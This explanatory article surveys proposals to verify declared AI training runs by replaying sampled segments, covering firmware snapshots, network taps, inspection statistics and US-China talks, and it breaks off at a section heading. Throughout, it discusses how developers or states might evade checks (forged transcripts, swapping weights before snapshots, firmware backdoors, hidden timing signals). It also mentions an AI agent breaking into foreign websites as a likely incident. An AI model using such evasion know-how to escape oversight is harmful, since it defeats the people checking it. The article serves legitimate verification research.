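# Governance and treaty proposals that rely on re-executing declared training runs

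## What it means to check a training run by repeating part of it

Replay is a proposed way of checking how a developer trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer, or the state where it works, first declares the training run to an outside body by reporting the procedure, the data and the amount of computing. The outside body then repeats randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that both sides trust, and compares its results with those the developer recorded. Since 2023, researchers have proposed replay both to regulators who oversee domestic companies and to states that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Replay is still a research idea. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI nascent.

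### How developers train a large model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training starts from random weights, which a computer can generate from a short number called a seed, and then proceeds in steps. At each step the computers take a batch of examples from the training data, measure how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones, and work out the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move for the error to grow fastest. They then move every weight a little the other way. If W stands for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate (a setting that controls the size of the move), one step is

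W(new) = W(old) − η · g

A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the final weights depend on the seed, the settings, and all the batches and their order. Anyone who starts from the same weights and uses the same batches and settings will end up with almost the same weights, and replay relies on this.

The largest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split the weights across many specialised chips that run in step, sometimes thousands of them for weeks or months. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, whether or not anyone plans to repeat part of the run. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at that moment, together with the optimiser's state (the running totals that many training methods carry over from earlier steps). The steps between two saved checkpoints form a segment.

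A training run's size is usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The language model GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which started much of the work on replay as a tool of government, converts such totals into chip time: at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rated speed of an NVIDIA H100 chip, GPT-3 would occupy ten chips for a year. At the same speed, 10²⁵ operations would occupy a little over 300 chips for a year, or 10,000 chips for less than two weeks.

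### Why the finished model is poor evidence

Counting a finished model's weights and testing it on questions does not reveal how many training steps the developer ran or on which data. Each step overwrites the previous weights, and many different sequences of steps could lead from the same starting weights to the same final ones. Watching the data centre from outside does not help much either because, as Shavit points out, training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in the code and the data. Baker and colleagues add that tests of a company's public products miss whatever it runs in private, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tester's queries and arrange for different answers.

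This matters because lawmakers have begun to base developers' legal duties on the amount of computing used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, gives three reasons for using this measure: it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and it is "verifiable after training". The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

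Whether reported training compute can be verified depends on who holds the records, and at present the provider does. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider what a regulator could do without access to the hardware. It could ask for two estimates of the total, one based on the chips and one on the size of the model, and treat a tenfold difference as a warning sign. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a provider could pass by inventing two consistent figures. Erben and colleagues say that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting and that direct verification would need access to the hardware. Regulators could also ask the cloud companies that rent out the chips. This works less well where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, or where the developer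 has spread a run over several clouds. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China all include self-reporting by developers, but that this does not replace outside verification. Self-reporting can also be sparse. According to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires nearly a year after the requirement took effect, and all four make small or open-source models.

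### The procedure

To make its declaration checkable by replay, the developer keeps a training transcript containing everything another party would need to repeat the run: the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and the intermediate checkpoints. Computer scientists call the party whose work is checked the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In domestic regulation, the prover is a company and the verifier is a government agency. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state, answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier another state or an international body.

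The prover first gives the verifier a commitment to the transcript, in the form of a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole record with a standard formula. Changing a single number in the record changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same string, so the hash commits the prover to one transcript without disclosing any of it. The verifier then draws segments at random. The commitment must come before the draw because a prover who knew the draw beforehand could prepare those segments honestly and invent the rest, and one who had committed to nothing could make up suitable data afterwards. Recent designs for monitoring data centres keep the same order. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world gives the verifier hashes of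 the traffic, and the data behind the hashes later go to a secure cluster for replay, without the verifier seeing them.

For each sampled segment, the prover opens that part of the record. Someone loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, runs the recorded batches with the recorded settings, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at the end. Shavit places this work in a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides accept and that has no connection to any outside network. The prover's data and weights stay inside the cluster, and only the result of the check leaves. Because hardware and software introduce small differences between repetitions of the same computation, known as nondeterminism, the verifier accepts any result within an agreed distance of the recorded checkpoint.

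A verifier could in principle repeat the entire run, but that would take as much computing as the original. Repeating only a sample of its segments reduces the computing in proportion. If the prover saves checkpoints less often, it needs less storage (each checkpoint may take up terabytes), but the verifier needs more computing to replay each segment.

If the segments match, the verifier has reason to believe the transcript and can use it to check whether the training run followed the rules. The transcript contains the number of steps and the size of the model, which give the total computation used. It also contains the data, the share of steps that used a particular training method, and the final weights. The parties can run agreed tests on those weights inside the same cluster.

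The idea of repeating selected segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to let the owner of a stolen model prove that it had done the training, and to let someone who outsources training to untrusted computers check that the work was done. The scheme relies on a log of checkpoints and data that the real trainer accumulates during training and a thief would have to fabricate. Jia and colleagues argued that fabricating the log would take at least as much work as training, though later researchers found forgeries that took less. They also remarked that the law might fix the permitted distance between the two results, and *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a paper on privacy, names a regulator as a possible verifier. Shavit adapted the scheme to governance in 2023 and regards the resulting problem as strictly harder than the original.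 A thief has only the final model, but a developer who breaks a rule has the true transcript to start from when composing a false one, and may willingly use twice the original computing to get a forbidden model past inspectors. Shavit leaves a provably secure solution to future work.

### A toy example

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10,000 steps. It saves its starting weights as checkpoint 0 and then saves a checkpoint after every 1,000 steps, numbered 1 to 10, which divides the run into ten segments. The rules forbid training on a certain class of biological data. The developer used such data in segment 7 (steps 6,001 to 7,000) and replaced it with harmless text in the transcript. It hands over the hash.

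The verifier draws segments 3 and 7. For segment 3, it loads checkpoint 2, runs 1,000 steps on the declared batches, and gets weights within the permitted distance of checkpoint 3. For segment 7, it loads checkpoint 6 and does the same with the harmless text, but the resulting weights do not match checkpoint 7 because the developer used different data in the real run. The developer cannot produce the true batches, since they do not match the hash, and it cannot explain the mismatch as noise if the gap is many times the permitted distance.

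That was a lucky draw. With one false segment in ten and two replays, the verifier catches the developer one time in five. The odds improve quickly when the false part is larger:

| Segments replayed | Share of the run's computing | 1 false segment | 3 false segments | 5 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 71% | 92% |
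| 5 | 50% | 50% | 92% | 99.6% |

Real runs can have many more segments, which helps the verifier a good deal. If 30% of a thousand segments are false, replaying ten at random finds at least one of them about 97% of the time, using 1% of the run's computing. If only one of the thousand is false, ten random replays find it 1% of the time. This hardly matters for a rule about the bulk of the data, but it matters for a rule about total computing, because a developer who ran 20,000 steps and declared 10,000 might put all the undeclared steps in one segment. The weights would probably change conspicuously across that segment, and partly for that reason Jia and colleagues had their verifier pick the segments with the largest changes.

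The verifier also needs to check the starting point. If checkpoint 0 is actually the end of an earlier, undeclared run, all ten segments will match even though the declared total is false. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

### Why a modest chance of discovery may be enough

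A one-in-five chance of catching a cheat can deter only an opponent who cares about being caught. The proposals assume such an opponent, called a covert adversary, who will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The term comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell argued that it fits many commercial, political and diplomatic settings, where nobody can count on honesty but the parties cannot risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation that come with exposure.

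The deterrence factor, ε, is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. One cryptographic protocol works much like sampling segments of a training run. One party prepares two scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other opens one at random to check whether it is sound, which gives an ε of one half. With ten copies, ε rises to nine tenths. An adversary may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating, so the protocol's designers have to set ε high enough for the case in hand.

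If cheating brings a gain G when undetected and a loss L when detected, and ε is the probability of detection, cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − ε) · G > ε · L. A loss of more than four times the gain is therefore enough to deter cheating at ε = 0.2, and any loss larger than the gain is enough at ε = 0.5. The chance of being caught at least once also rises with repeated cheating. A developer who falsifies one segment in each of ten runs, and faces two replays in each (ε = 0.2 per run), has about an 11% chance of getting through all ten undetected.

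Shavit defines the covert adversary more simply, as a prover who may benefit from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover gains nothing by refusing inspection, provided that everyone treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The assumption that provers behave this way seems sound for a listed company. It is shakier for a government that already intends to leave the treaty, or for one that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage, since no plausible loss L may then outweigh the gain G.

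### Declared and undeclared runs

Repeating part of a training run can only check a run that has been declared. If the developer in the toy example secretly trained a much larger model in a second building full of chips, all ten segments of the declared run would still match. The verifier's finding would be correct, but it would not reveal the larger model.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. A verifier must establish that declared uses of large-scale computing, which for them means thousands of high-end chips over several months, are as described and within the rules. It must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether on chips it knows about or in data centres hidden from it. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction in the European setting, between a provider who under-reports a run and one who never reports it. Replay can show that a declaration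 is accurate and provide evidence for judging whether the declared run was lawful, but it cannot find an undeclared run. Shavit notes that if companies volunteered transcripts of their large runs, this would not prove that they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models".

Other tools have to close that gap, and they are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to detect undeclared work from the electric current a chip draws. Periods of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on its scale, and periods with other work, including a hidden job running beside the declared one, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap, so some hidden work would pass as declared.

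More replay cannot make up for a poor count of chips. Baker and colleagues reason that a prover who intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the regime's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. A state that faces strict replay but a careless chip count does not need to forge a transcript, because it can train the forbidden model on chips the verifier has never counted. Shavit's design therefore ties each transcript to records taken from the chips themselves, and depends on a register of who owns them.

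## What the proposals since 2023 would have states agree and check

No government has yet agreed to let another replay its training runs. The existing proposals come from researchers and differ on the rule states should adopt, the size of run it should cover, who should do the checking, and how much should depend on replay. A 2023 design depended on replay entirely. Later proposals kept it but relied on it less, largely because it needs machines that rival states both trust, and nobody has yet shown that two rivals could build them.

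### Replay at the centre

Shavit would apply the rules to training runs that use more than H operations, a threshold the parties would choose. A government could require developers to report runs above H. It could also forbid such runs without prior approval, and approve only developers who accept conditions such as tighter security against theft of the model. Or it could require safety work on the finished model. Such work costs money, and a company or state has less reason to skip it if it knows its rivals must pay for it too.

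Rules can combine several conditions. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer that has used more than a set amount of computing to teach a model to write code by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may not train it beyond a set score on chosen tests. It is still unclear where to set such limits, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

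Replay would let inspectors check the rule against what the physical chips computed. At random moments, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would save a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. Each hash covers only a fragment of the model and reveals nothing by itself, so the prover has to supply a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Replay tests whether that transcript is genuine. If the test can be fooled, inspectors have no reliable account of what produced the hashes.

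The inspectors would work for the verifier, and a consortium of governments would keep the directory of who owns which chip. For each chip drawn at random, an inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can happen in the data centre, or the owner can take out the storage drives and send the chip to a neutral site, which would suit a state that does not want foreign inspectors in its buildings.

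The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Let C be the number of chips in the pool, and n the number that a run of H operations occupies for a monitoring period of 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that works throughout the period has about a 95% chance of holding at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability

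q = 0.95 · n / C

and s inspections expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. Shavit works through a case with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations. The run occupies some 1,270 chips for the 30 days, so q is about 0.00012. For a 90% chance of discovery, inspectors must examine roughly 19,000 chips in each period, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year that makes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

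Smaller runs are much harder to find. In a pool of 100,000 H100 chips, the same 90% chance of detection takes about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, but only 60 for a run four hundred times larger. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least 2H operations, where H is the agreed limit, because a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation. The developer might have stopped there. To cover every run of 10²⁵ operations, states would have to set H at half that figure.

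The estimate of 232 inspectors for ten million chips may already be low. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. It also grows as chips get faster, because a run of a given size then uses fewer of them.

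Shavit presents the design as a set of problems for others to solve, the first of which is to find a secure test for transcripts. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find those chips. Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish model training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme. The regime could then verify activity only on the chips that a prover had let it monitor. Some kinds of reinforcement learning generate their data during training, so the prover cannot commit to those data at the start.

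### Inspectors and cables instead of code

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider what states could do before these problems are solved. They discuss how to detect training runs that exceed an agreed number of operations or lack a licence, and data centres that exceed a cap on computing capacity or networking. They propose no number of their own, though they put the largest runs of the time at about 10²⁵ operations.

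"Verification methods for international AI agreements" (2024) describes ten methods. A state can use five of them without the permission of the state it is monitoring: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and records of large payments. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two require chips that report their location or report a prohibited use. Inspections could be periodic or continuous, or a state could demand one at short notice when it suspected a violation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

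None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe involves re-executing training. Inspectors would only study chip logs and training transcripts, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that doctored logs could be used to evade a data-centre inspection. They also expect inspections to reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs, so their scheme needs new hardware for its main purpose, although much of the rest could start soon. They leave the structure and powers of the inspecting body to later work.

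In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a harder case, in which the United States and China check each other and each can put the full resources of a state into cheating. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Under their proposal, the parties would agree a ceiling on total training compute. International inspectors would first count the chips and install cameras. Data-centre operators would then keep a register of what the chips did, and show that the unexplained hours were too few for a run above the ceiling.

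Replay is one way to confirm entries in that register, but Scher and Thiergart caution that it requires access to code and weights, which a government might by then guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. It also requires a data centre that both sides believe will leak nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

If states needed verification soon, they would first limit the connections between chips. Operators would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange gradients with other pods fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check this from the networking equipment and camera footage without seeing any code. The limits would hamper permitted work with images and video, and a change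 in training methods might defeat them. Slow connections can help enforce a ceiling on the size of training runs, but a rule about training data would still need replay, because someone has to examine the run itself.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could have a chip registry and physical counts in under a year. A secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each chip might take less than two years to design and test, and comparable security inside the chips themselves might take three to five. They say that most of the mechanisms need years of research, but that states could make up for much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. Their optimism therefore depends on political will, which they assume from the outset.

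### Replay as one of several layers

Baker and colleagues published the most detailed plan in 2025. It covers the large-scale use of finished models as well as training. States might agree to test powerful models regularly for dangerous abilities, to stop developing a model while its risks are unmanageable, or to give other countries access to their best models. The plan sets its threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for months, so the number of operations this represents rises as chips improve. Baker and colleagues add that it might be practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips.

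A threshold of this kind limits the rules that states can check. Baker and colleagues consider a rule on 90% of a large model's training data within their scope. A rule on all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. They also do not expect any ceiling to hold forever, since more efficient chips and algorithms keep making a given capability cheaper to reach. Verification would let governments examine the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

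Replay can confirm only that declared work took place as described, so Baker and colleagues pair it with sensors whose readings, such as how much power the chips draw, indicate how much computing took place in total. Replay, the sensors, separate tests of the declared models, and a check on where chips go after manufacture make up one layer of verification.

Each of the five other layers is meant to check both declared and undeclared computing by itself. Two are technical: security features inside the chips, and network taps that record the data passing between chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If someone found an easy way to forge training transcripts, the layer that includes replay would lose much of its value, but the other five could still detect the cheating, whereas the same discovery would undermine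 the whole regime in Shavit's design.

The six layers are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things the network-tap layer still lacks, and say the sensor layer probably needs them too. Two states that could not agree on shared trusted clusters might therefore lose both layers that work from outside the chip. They would then have only the chips' own security features, which so far have a mixed record against hackers, and the methods that depend on people.

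Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the closest to being ready because they need no new technology, though their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The main gap for replay is a set of tests for deliberately deceptive data and code.

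The proposals do not specify who should inspect, beyond a government body or a third party. They do suggest how an inspectorate might respond to an unclear result, which replay can produce because it works with samples and tolerances. The inspectorate could ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and finally call for a temporary pause of the computers concerned or a partial penalty.

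Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed a similar combination the same year. In one scheme from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the parties install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre that can run computations without exposing private information. Political prospects vary by subject, and detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe obstacles. *Verification for International AI Governance* also addresses how much harder it is to prove that something did not happen than that it did, a difficulty that keeps replay from ruling out undeclared runs.

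### Halting large runs first

A ban on large training runs changes the purpose of replay. Scher and Thiergart had already observed that states could switch chips off in an emergency to stop training. They considered this a stopgap, because permitted AI systems might by then be producing great economic value or supporting critical services.

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move them to sites that an international agency could monitor. A cluster of 16 H100s running at its rated speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. To check how chips are used, the agency could rely on inspectors, cameras, measurements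 of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. If no method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to turn the chips off.

Replay would be much easier under such a ceiling. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips could do in about a week. Replay would also come later, because the halt would rely on chip counts and physical control to take effect. Operators could then use replay as one way to show that a permitted workload was what they claimed. But this approach requires the most restrictive rule in any of these proposals, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

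### Taps first, tests later

The 2026 designs are meant to reduce how much the parties must trust each other's chips. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), network taps supply the evidence by default, and checks on the chips' memory are optional. As in replay, the verifier samples at random from records committed in advance. The samples are examined on isolated machines. If zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else) become practical, they could replace this examination.

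Capturing evidence is separate from evaluating it, so two states could in principle install the taps before settling every detail of the tests. The rule also covers more than it did in 2023. The records can identify each pass of data through a model, along with the hardware and the time, so states could use the system to check a ban on training or a rule that a data centre may run only approved models. Some researchers would begin with such a rule and leave replaying training for later.

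This work is also being discussed outside the specialist literature. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum explainer of a draft proposal by Cankaya, compares the problem with Cold War nuclear agreements, which the two sides reached without trusting each other. It directs readers who want to help to the verification page of *AI 2040*, a project the forecasting group AI Futures published in July 2026.

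The latest contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came from the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It begins with how to turn a political goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, then sets out three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which it treats as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods together so that both would trust the result. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will take further research, testing and work with governments and industry.

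### What the designs take for granted

The table compares the designs on four assumptions. Logging inside the chip has gone from a requirement to an option, because taps or other external devices can replace it. Almost every technical method still requires physical access to the hardware, and most plans still need a machine that both sides trust. The plan by Wasil and colleagues doesn't need such a machine, but only because its inspectors never repeat a computation.

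| Proposal | Logging in the chip | Trusted inspectors | Access to hardware | Mutually trusted machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Yes, in firmware | Yes, to examine sampled chips | Yes, on site or at a neutral site | Yes, for replay |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Probably, if inspections are to reveal training runs | Yes, for three of the ten methods | Yes, for inspections | No |
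| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Optional | Yes, to count chips and check cabling | Yes | Only for replay |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | In one layer of six | Yes, to check devices for tampering | Yes, for taps and sensors | Yes, for replay and probably for other analysis |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) | Special-purpose hardware in the data centre | Both sides must verify the shared data centre | Yes, to install the hardware | Yes |
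| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Optional | Yes, from an international agency | Yes, at monitored sites | Only for rerunning workloads |
| *A system overview* (2026) | Optional addition to taps | Design assumes little trust | Yes, to install taps | Isolated machines, or zero-knowledge proofs later |

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are not negotiating over any of these designs. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mainly about how to warn each other when something goes wrong. The talks go back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States initially issued no matching statement.

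On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Relations were poor. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, which China denied. Replay on a shared cluster would require each side to load its most valuable models onto machines the other had helped to build.

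After a second summit in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to set up a way to report incidents, but not to discuss comprehensive governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger for a report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

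Even an incident channel needs domestic rules that do not yet exist. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal body that tests AI models has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides them among several ministries and agencies, and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Both countries would have to build an inspectorate on the scale Shavit describes almost from nothing.

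Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent's aims for the dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up the direct channel for serious incidents. Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It concerns the use of finished models, so replaying training runs could not show whether either side was keeping it. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

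## Recording what the chips did: firmware logs and network taps

Replay can confirm that a training transcript describes a genuine computation, but it cannot show which chips did the work, or when. A developer could train a permitted model in January and keep the transcript. In March, it could train a forbidden model on the same chips and tell the verifier that they were training the permitted one. Every replayed segment would match, because the January run really took place. Requiring a hash of the transcript in advance would not help, since the developer could submit the January transcript's hash on 1 March.

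The developer might also try to invent a run. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that a developer who supplies every commitment may be able to fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never happened. The verifier therefore needs evidence that dates from the time of the computation and that the developer did not produce alone. Shavit would get this evidence from the chips' own memory, while most of the 2026 designs record the data passing through the network cables.

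### A snapshot of the chip's memory

Each chip holds a slice of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step, so the shard reflects all the training so far. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

Shavit would have each chip record its shard as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
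2. The chip sends a copy of the shard to its host, the ordinary processor that manages it, and the host saves the copy on the developer's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region of memory.
4. The chip either writes the hash to a small permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with a secret key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges the hash.

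Storing the hash of the weights on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection. When an inspector later collects the hash, the developer has to produce the saved copy of the weights as well as the training transcript. Replaying the training run reproduces the weights only approximately, so the verifier can compare its result with the saved copy but not with the hash.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model's weights just before each one and put the real weights back afterwards. Having a central server request the snapshots has a similar weakness, since the developer could delay the server's signal while swapping the weights.

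Snapshots slow training because the chips work in step, and the others may have to wait while one is frozen. In Shavit's example of a run on about 1,270 chips, with a snapshot every ten days per chip, some chip would freeze about every 11 minutes. With 100,000 chips, one would freeze about every nine seconds. If each chip took a snapshot only every hundred days, its chance of holding one after 30 days of work would fall from 95% to 26%, and inspectors would have to examine almost four times as many chips. Less frequent snapshots might be acceptable for the very largest runs, which inspectors can find with few samples.

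### Who controls the firmware

The developer has the chips and could install firmware that takes no snapshots. To prevent this, the chips must run only firmware that the chipmaker has cryptographically signed, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that log snapshots. NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

Chipmakers may already have signed older firmware versions that do not log, so the chips also need anti-rollback protection, which prevents anyone from reinstalling an earlier version. A developer might still delay the update until just before an inspection. Detecting this would require remote attestation at an earlier date, in which the chip sends a signed report of the firmware it is running.

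None of these measures works if the chipmaker is helping the developer. Shavit notes that the two could build in a back door that turns off logging. This matters a great deal for an agreement between the United States and China, because a Chinese inspector checking NVIDIA chips in an American data centre would rely on firmware written by an American company.

The developer can also attack the chip physically. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signature checks and attestation. He proposes inspecting chips for damage afterwards, arguing that most such attacks leave marks that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. His estimates of how many chips to inspect depend on this, because they count finding a tampered chip as a detection. If a state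 learned to tamper without leaving marks, inspecting 19,000 chips a month would prove very little. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more pessimistic and says full assurance against a highly capable opponent may never be possible, so someone has to guard the hardware.

### Weights, other programs and older chips

Even reliable firmware has to locate the weights in the chip's memory, and their location varies between training programs. Shavit suggests that the developer could name the region, and the chip could log it together with a copy of the compiled program. The verifier would later compare that program with the developer's source code to check whether the region held the weights. Developers may refuse to show their source code, so this check would probably need the same protection as replay. Alternatively, a server the verifier trusts could check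 and sign each program before the chip would run it, much as iPhones run only signed programs. Shavit considers this more invasive, and it would let a foreign verifier delay the developer's work.

Telling training apart from other heavy computing is harder. Every chip could occasionally save a copy of its memory and code, so the verifier could later work out which copies came from training. Answering users' questions with a finished model is a fairly easy case, because the model's weights are in memory and the verifier can check them in much the same way. Shavit would also like to exempt chips for teaching and small research projects, perhaps by limiting their connections so they could not join a large run. But the verifier would then need to confirm how the chips had been connected.

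Chips without the necessary security features might still keep logs if they were permanently attached to a host processor that had them. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and any that cannot log limit how small a run the regime can reliably detect. These chips should matter less as newer ones overtake them, although a state preparing to cheat would have good reason to keep them.

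### Recording the traffic instead

A cable is easier to monitor than a chip, and a network tap monitors it without interrupting the connection. Financial exchanges already use taps, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp its trading traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that taps usually collect the content of traffic so that another cluster can rerun the work, whereas the limits on connections that Scher and Thiergart proposed use only the amount and rate of traffic.

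In *A system overview*, the developer's machines sit inside a closed perimeter, and every cable that crosses it passes through a tap. The tap hashes each group of packets without interpreting the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data.

The developer has to be sure that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre therefore gives the developer an identical copy of the signal, which it checks against hashes recomputed from its own record of the traffic. The signal also passes through one of the developer's devices, which receives and retransmits it to remove any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device has not changed the hashes. Timestamps from the tap could carry a hidden message in their last digits, so the tap adds none and each side records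 when the hashes arrive.

Later the verifier picks intervals of the record at random. Hashes do not line up with files, so an interval has to be long enough to contain whole files, unless the developer supplies a manifest matching hashes to files. The developer then loads the data for those intervals into isolated machines in its own data centre. If any data are missing or do not match the hashes, the developer fails the check. If they match, the machines repeat the computation that supposedly produced them. A mismatch at this stage leads to an investigation, because a technical fault could also cause it. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the volume of traffic.

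This arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust. *A system overview* cites researchers who altered a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It also reports that in three decades of work on nuclear verification, researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple circuits. In the tap design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the only parts both sides need to trust are a few that do no computing, such as the splitter. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which can be inspected under a microscope.

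### Where the taps go

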